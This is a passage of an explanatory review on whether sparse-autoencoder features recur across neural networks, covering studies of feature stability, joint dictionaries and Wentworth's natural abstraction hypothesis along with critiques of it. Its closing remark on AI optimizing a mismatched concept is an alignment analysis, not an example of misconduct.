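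Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one, once by their directions d and once by their weights w. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less) for both d and w. Only 30 per cent of features were shared for a layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, compared with 42 per cent for a layer of Pythia-160M, with about 33,000. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in a Pythia SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so a second run would not necessarily find the same feature even if its meaning is clear.

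Any comparison of SAE features between models needs a baseline from two SAEs trained on the same model. If SAEs trained on different models share only 30 per cent of their features, but two SAEs trained on the same model also share only 30 per cent, the comparison has not detected any difference between the models. The low overlap is then not evidence against universality. The baseline has to use the same kind of SAE, dictionary size and matching rule as the comparison between models. Wang and colleagues included such a baseline, which is why the small effect of architecture they found is informative. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their poor matches could mean either that the models had different features or that the SAEs had split the same features differently.

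A shared seed can also create false agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that it had initialized every SAE in its public Gemma 2 collection with the same seed. Lan and colleagues took their Gemma 2 dictionaries from this collection, but the effect on their comparison may be small because the two models' layers have different widths.

Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

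### Stable and unstable features

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked which features fail to recur and whether they matter. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features and a different seed, on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. About 52 per cent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

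The researchers then deleted features from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Because unstable features are active less often, the researchers deleted four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Deleting stable features still worsened both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automatically written explanations mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of unstable features, compared with 11 per cent of stable ones.

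Individual unstable features rarely recurred across SAEs, but together they occupied much the same subspace in each one. Different SAEs may therefore represent the same subspace using different directions. To test whether this could cause instability, the researchers made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a direction found in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This shows that the mechanism can cause instability, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2. The result fits a 2015 suggestion by Li and colleagues that networks share subspaces but not the particular neurons that span them.

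As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable, although automatic explanations of the features could still score well. Stability therefore seems to reflect something the language model learned. It also depends on the type of SAE. At a similar sparsity, SAEs with the penalty had a larger share of stable features than TopK SAEs (81 per cent against 52) but explained less of the variation in activations (83 per cent against 89). A researcher could thus make features look more universal by choosing a less accurate SAE.

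Training 96 SAEs takes a lot of compute, so in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict feature stability from a single SAE. The best single predictor was crowding, a feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, crowding ranked the stable one higher about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for how often a feature is active. Combining six such statistics raised the figure to 87 per cent.

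Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, that SAEs would reliably find isolated directions and divide crowded regions differently each time. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches scored 0.03 or less. This suggests that most of the matches were genuine rather than a result of crowding, which makes it easy for a feature to lie within 45 degrees of a wrong direction.

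The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, one type of SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of its features closely matched the reference's. At 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. Two SAEs can therefore both do well on reconstruction, the usual quality check, while having few closely matching features.

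### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a more optimistic explanation of why SAEs disagree. They assume that a model builds each representation by adding up a few features from a fixed set, which they call atomic. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary can reproduce the representations exactly with fewer features per input. Any dictionary with fewer features in total would need at least twice as many for some inputs.

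Their example is a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word until the person sees a tree on its own and has to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" soon become more efficient.

Real SAEs are probably too small to hold every atomic feature. Peng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a good dictionary of size m will still contain feature i if

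p_i ≥ C · T(m)

Here p_i is the share of inputs on which feature i is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and more features qualify. Larger SAEs should therefore learn the same common features as smaller SAEs, plus rarer ones.

The test used SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features, trained on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70 per cent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the share was never above 15 per cent.

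This may be consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries overlap less. The proportion of shared features can fall while their number rises, if most of the added features are rare and hard to recover reliably. Thirty per cent of the Llama dictionary is about 39,000 features, more than the entire Pythia dictionary.

Universality requires the same features to appear in different models, so finding them in SAEs of different sizes trained on one model does not establish it. Between the largest SAEs for the two embedding models, only about 11,000 features (8 per cent) matched with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21 per cent) matched at a threshold of 0.5. The matches include quite specific features, such as those for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. Peng and colleagues suggest that different models may draw on one common set of atomic features. These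 matches are compatible with that, but showing how much of the mismatch comes from the SAEs would require comparing SAEs of this size trained on the same model.

### One dictionary for two models

Researchers can avoid the matching step by training a single dictionary on both models. One such dictionary is the crosscoder, which Barez and colleagues describe as encoding several sets of activations into one list of features and rebuilding each set with its own decoder. Each feature has one activation but a separate direction in each model. Researchers count a feature as shared if it contributes substantially to rebuilding both models' activations.

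*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied this idea to several image models and found many features that were consistently active across the models and important for reconstructing each model's activations. These features ranged from colours and textures to object parts and faces. Other features were specific to one model, such as DinoV2. The joint dictionary recovered a significant fraction of the features that separate SAEs had found, but also contained shared features that did not seem to appear in any separate SAE.

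Those extra features might be real ones that separate SAEs missed, or products of the joint training. A joint dictionary has limited space, which favors one feature that serves both models over two separate ones. For example, if a set of photographs contains few furry animals other than dogs, a single joint feature could represent one model's dog feature and the other's fur feature, and the researchers would wrongly count it as shared. The strength of this bias depends on the dictionary's size and on how its loss counts a shared feature. Wang and colleagues warn that a crosscoder may also do the opposite and split one abstract concept into two features because each model responds most strongly to different examples.

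In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues extended joint training from features to circuits. They trained shared features across many layers of two large image models at once. For each category of image, they pruned each model's circuit down to the features it needed. The features that remained in both circuits, typically a few hundred per pair of models, were enough to retain 89 to 98 per cent of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other shared features remained in only one model's circuit, so two models can represent the same thing without both using it for the same task.

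This is stronger evidence than a count of shared features, because it tests whether the models use those features to classify. It does not remove the possible bias, since the same joint training that might favour shared features also produced the circuits. That bias is a harder way to explain the researchers' transfer experiment, in which they moved a category from one model to another without further training the receiving model. The result suggests that the shared features have a similar function in both. Training a joint dictionary on mismatched pairs, with one model's activations for one photograph and the other model's activations for an unrelated one, would check for bias directly. Any features that still looked shared would come from the method.

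## Universality as evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis

If separately trained networks learn the same features, it may be because the world makes those features worth learning. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment theory, has built a research programme on this idea. His natural abstraction hypothesis goes further than universality because it covers many kinds of learner, including people, and is meant to explain why they should learn the same abstractions.

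### Three claims

Wentworth's project introduction, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that most of the information about a physical system usually doesn't matter far away from it. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. In a sealed box of gas, chaotic collisions soon erase any usable trace of where each molecule began, leaving only a few conserved quantities such as the total energy.

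The second claim, convergence, is that a wide variety of learners will use approximately the same summaries. The third, human-compatibility, is that people use these summaries too, in everyday concepts such as trees and cars. Convergence could hold without human-compatibility if different machines learned the same concepts but no person had them.

The hypothesis matters for alignment because people care about things like trees and other people, not about the quantum states that make them up. An AI meant to pursue human values therefore needs concepts of these things. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* adds that the AI's own goals have to connect to the same concepts, so keeping track of what humans mean by their words isn't enough. If the hypothesis is true, a capable AI would already have most of these concepts, and researchers would need to find them and match them to ours. Wentworth once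 estimated at least an 85 per cent chance that the hypothesis is true and that the things humans care about are natural abstractions. He was less sure about human values themselves, which can differ widely between cultures.

### Natural latents

A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a natural latent by two conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world and Λ a summary of what they have in common. The first condition, mediation, is that the parts are independent of each other given the summary:

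P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Someone who knows Λ thus learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. The second condition, redundancy, is that an observer can recover Λ from either part alone. Both conditions may hold only approximately.

An observer flips a coin with an unknown bias, meaning its probability of landing heads, in two batches of 1,000. If the first batch has 620 heads, the observer should expect about 620 in the second, so the batches are not independent. But an observer who already knows that the bias is 0.62 learns nothing about the second batch from the first, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. It also roughly satisfies redundancy, because the share of heads in either batch alone estimates the bias with a standard error of at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 0.016.

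The bias can be recovered only roughly because no batch determines it to every decimal place. Rounding it to the nearest tenth would make it easier to recover, but biases of 0.56 and 0.64 would both become 0.6, so the first batch would help predict the second even when the rounded bias is known. Two single flips provide too little data to estimate the bias well, so no good natural latent exists in that case.

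The number of parts also matters. An earlier version of the theory, described in *Calculating natural latents via resampling*, only required that all the parts but one give about as much information about the summary as all of them together. For example, 999 rolls of a biased die give almost as much information about its bias as 1,000 rolls. The 2025 version requires each part to provide enough information by itself. The coin example has only two batches, so leaving one out already means relying on the other alone, and the example meets this part of the stricter requirement too.

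Wentworth and Lorell use the coin to illustrate a theorem that any summary that makes the parts independent must contain whatever an observer could recover from each part separately. Their example of something recoverable is whether a batch has more heads or more tails. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing one batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

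The main result assumes that two agents, Alice and Bob, divide the world into the same two parts and make the same predictions about them, and that each has a latent that makes the parts independent. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" follows from the theorem, because Alice's latent is recoverable from each part and so Bob's latent must contain it. For the "only if", suppose Bob uses all of X₁ as his latent. The parts are then independent given his latent, since nothing about X₁ remains uncertain. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents' latents are natural, each determines the other.

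These assumptions are demanding, since real networks never make exactly the same predictions. Wentworth acknowledges that the result can break down when predictions agree only approximately, although he thinks there are ways around this. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so Bob's latent could contain all of Alice's information, yet nobody could extract it.

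The theorem also does not show that learners will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition for why they might. A natural latent is the smallest summary that makes the parts independent, so a learner with limited capacity has a reason to use it when predicting one part from another.

### How universality entered the argument

Wentworth and Lorell treat convergence as an observed fact that needs a theory. They note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies have most of the candidate concepts before they hear the word. Neural networks contain interpretable features, and engineers have successfully merged different networks or grafted parts of one onto another.

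A reader on the forums where Wentworth publishes connected his hypothesis with interpretability in a comment on a summary of it from December 2021. The reader noted that interpretability researchers were discussing very similar ideas under the names "universality" and "convergent learning", and that these researchers had found recurring circuits as well as features. The reader gave the high-low frequency detectors as an example.

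A March 2023 review of Wentworth's programme made the connection explicit by splitting the hypothesis into two claims. The universality claim is that most cognitive systems learn and use similar abstractions. The redundant-information claim is that these abstractions are functions of information that many parts of a system carry. The rotation speed of a gear qualifies because the atoms in any small patch are enough to determine it, whereas the velocity of one atom does not qualify. Finding the same features in many networks supports the universality claim, but it is little evidence for the redundant-information claim unless researchers also check that the shared features are redundant in the data.

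The reviewers also identified a less obvious claim in the hypothesis, that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. A learner could track a gear's speed and its temperature, or it could track the speed times the temperature, the speed squared times the temperature, or any of endless other combinations. The hypothesis predicts that learners will track speed and temperature and ignore the combinations.

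One of the reviewers' main criticisms was the lack of experiments. Wentworth had planned to simulate physical systems in detail, calculate what information survives at a distance, and check whether networks trained on the simulations learned it. He eventually wanted to build an "abstraction thermometer" that could find the abstractions in any environment. Almost two years later, there had been no major tests, while interpretability researchers were already making progress on universality.

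Wentworth replied that he had run some fairly simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits. He said he was trying to find the right theory quickly rather than build an impressive case for it, and that for the details he had yet to settle, it was hard to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing. He agreed with several other criticisms, including that the results ignored how a mind encodes its abstractions. His reply is a fair defence of an unfinished theory, but it means that most of the evidence has to come from universality research, which was not designed to test the theory. Wentworth has also warned that anyone who tries to apply natural latents directly to language models is probably confused about the theory.

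### Does the agreement come from the world?

Networks that share features have usually also shared their training data, architecture and objective, any of which could explain the similarity. Two copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds share all three, so a match between them shows only that the matching features did not depend on the random starting weights.

Comparisons that change one of architecture, objective or training data are more informative. Wang and colleagues' comparison of a transformer with Mamba suggests that a shared architecture explains little of the similarity between their features, but both models were trained on the same text. Gabor filters appear in networks trained with or without labels, so they don't depend on one particular objective. Curve detectors appear in networks trained on scenes as well as on ImageNet, although the evidence for high-low frequency detectors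 in scene networks is weak.

The mouse study is some of the best evidence for Wentworth's view because a mouse brain differs from an image classifier in design, experience and goals. However, it concerns an early stage of vision, where a few features may simply be the most efficient way to encode almost any natural image. The evidence for higher-level features, such as dogs, comes mainly from networks that learned from human photographs and text.

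Critics have recently argued that networks are converging on the statistics of a human-scale record of the world. People choose what to photograph, use cameras built for the light that human eyes can see, and write about what interests them. Combining every dataset would make the record fuller, but it would still be at a human scale. On this view, a network trained only on quantum simulations or galaxy surveys might learn concepts that have no counterpart in ours.

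The same critics dispute Wentworth's favourite example, the gas. They argue that its entropy depends on how a physicist chooses to group the possible states, and that temperature has no single microscopic basis, since a gas of molecules and a gas of photons both have a temperature. The temperature argument seems weaker, because a natural latent has to be recoverable from different parts of one system but need not have the same microscopic basis in every system.

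The objection about data is harder to answer. If networks share our concepts because they learn from our data, then networks trained on human data should continue to share them, which would help with alignment. But developers could not rely on systems that learn mostly from other sources to share our concepts.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) is a related claim about overall geometry. It holds that as networks become more capable, they become more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, even when one network processes images and another text, because both are modelling the same reality. Wentworth and Lorell cite it as evidence of convergence, but overall geometry can match without any individual feature matching. A later test in chemistry compared models that represent molecules as strings, graphs or three-dimensional structures. Their representations were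 highly similar, and models that predict the forces between atoms became more alike as they improved. This extends the finding beyond everyday photographs and text, but the evidence still relies on similarity scores, which superposition can distort.

### Observers and goals

Whether a summary is natural also depends on how an observer divides up the world. The 2023 review gives the example of two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. If an observer describes them by their two positions, either position reveals which side they are on, so this information is redundant. It is no longer redundant if the observer describes the same particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, because only the midpoint reveals the side.

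Wentworth replied that physics favours some divisions over others because influences are local, so mixing variables from distant places would make no sense. The reviewers remained sceptical, since physicists routinely describe particles by their centre of mass. The translation theorem's assumption that the agents agree on how to divide the world is therefore substantial, especially if they have different senses.

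A critic argued in 2024 that a system's abstractions also depend on its goals. For example, two systems might be able to turn the pixels of a six-by-six grid black or white. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the middle square black and the rim white. If both have too little memory to treat every pixel separately, the first will probably develop concepts for the two halves and the second for the middle and the rim. The critic concluded that systems share abstractions mostly because the systems themselves are alike. Defenders can add conditions to the hypothesis, such as similar senses, constraints and goals, but then it no longer covers a wide variety of learners.

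One reply was that if both systems were put on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict what the other will do. Wentworth answered that an environment offers a discrete set of natural abstractions, and that a narrow system uses only some of them. A highly capable general system would use nearly all of them, because doing without them would take vastly more computation or data.

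This answer deals with the grid, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because two networks with different features may just have learned different subsets, as networks that do modular addition learn different frequencies. Better evidence against the hypothesis would be capable networks whose features vary continuously from one network to the next. The unstable sparse autoencoder features that point in different directions within a shared subspace slightly resemble this, but they come from repeated runs on one model, so the method may be causing the variation.

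### Convergent but contingent

Other critics accept that convergence is real but doubt that it would hold for a different kind of learner. They compare it to convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs developed similar bodies because they all needed to swim fast. But that shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look very different. If the analogy holds, natural latents are one of several sources of convergence.

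A reader objected that convergent evolution can't be separated from the physical laws behind it, since wings would not keep evolving if the laws of flight did not make them useful. That is true, but it leaves open how much the learner contributes. Another researcher reported that a model trained on a small collection of text memorized it and learned nothing that transferred, while the same design trained on a collection too large to memorize learned concepts that also applied to novels it had not seen. This informal result suggests that even identical designs may need the right training pressure to converge.

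### From networks to people

Even if networks converge because of the structure of the world, their concepts might not match human ones. High-low frequency detectors recur across image networks, but people had no everyday concept for them. Human vision may use something similar unconsciously. Networks that learn modular addition converge on an algorithm built from waves, which is not how people do sums.

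Even features that seem human can differ from ours in ways that ordinary examples don't reveal. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. One possible reason is that human vision evolved on moving scenes instead of single snapshots. Wentworth also suggests that the design of convolutional networks favours repeating patterns such as texture. Both explanations are plausible, and together they imply that how closely a network's features match ours depends on its training data and design.

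Adversarial images show the difference more clearly. A classifier may agree with people about nearly every photograph of an apple, yet a change that people barely notice can make it label the apple a toaster with high confidence. In one study, researchers trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. Fooling these classifiers took changes that made sense to people, such as turning an elephant green and adding spikes to make it a dinosaur. Classifiers can therefore learn a more human-like concept from ordinary images, but standard training had not produced it.

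An AI that strongly optimizes for its own version of a human concept may end up in the unusual cases where its version and ours disagree, so a match on ordinary examples is not enough for alignment.
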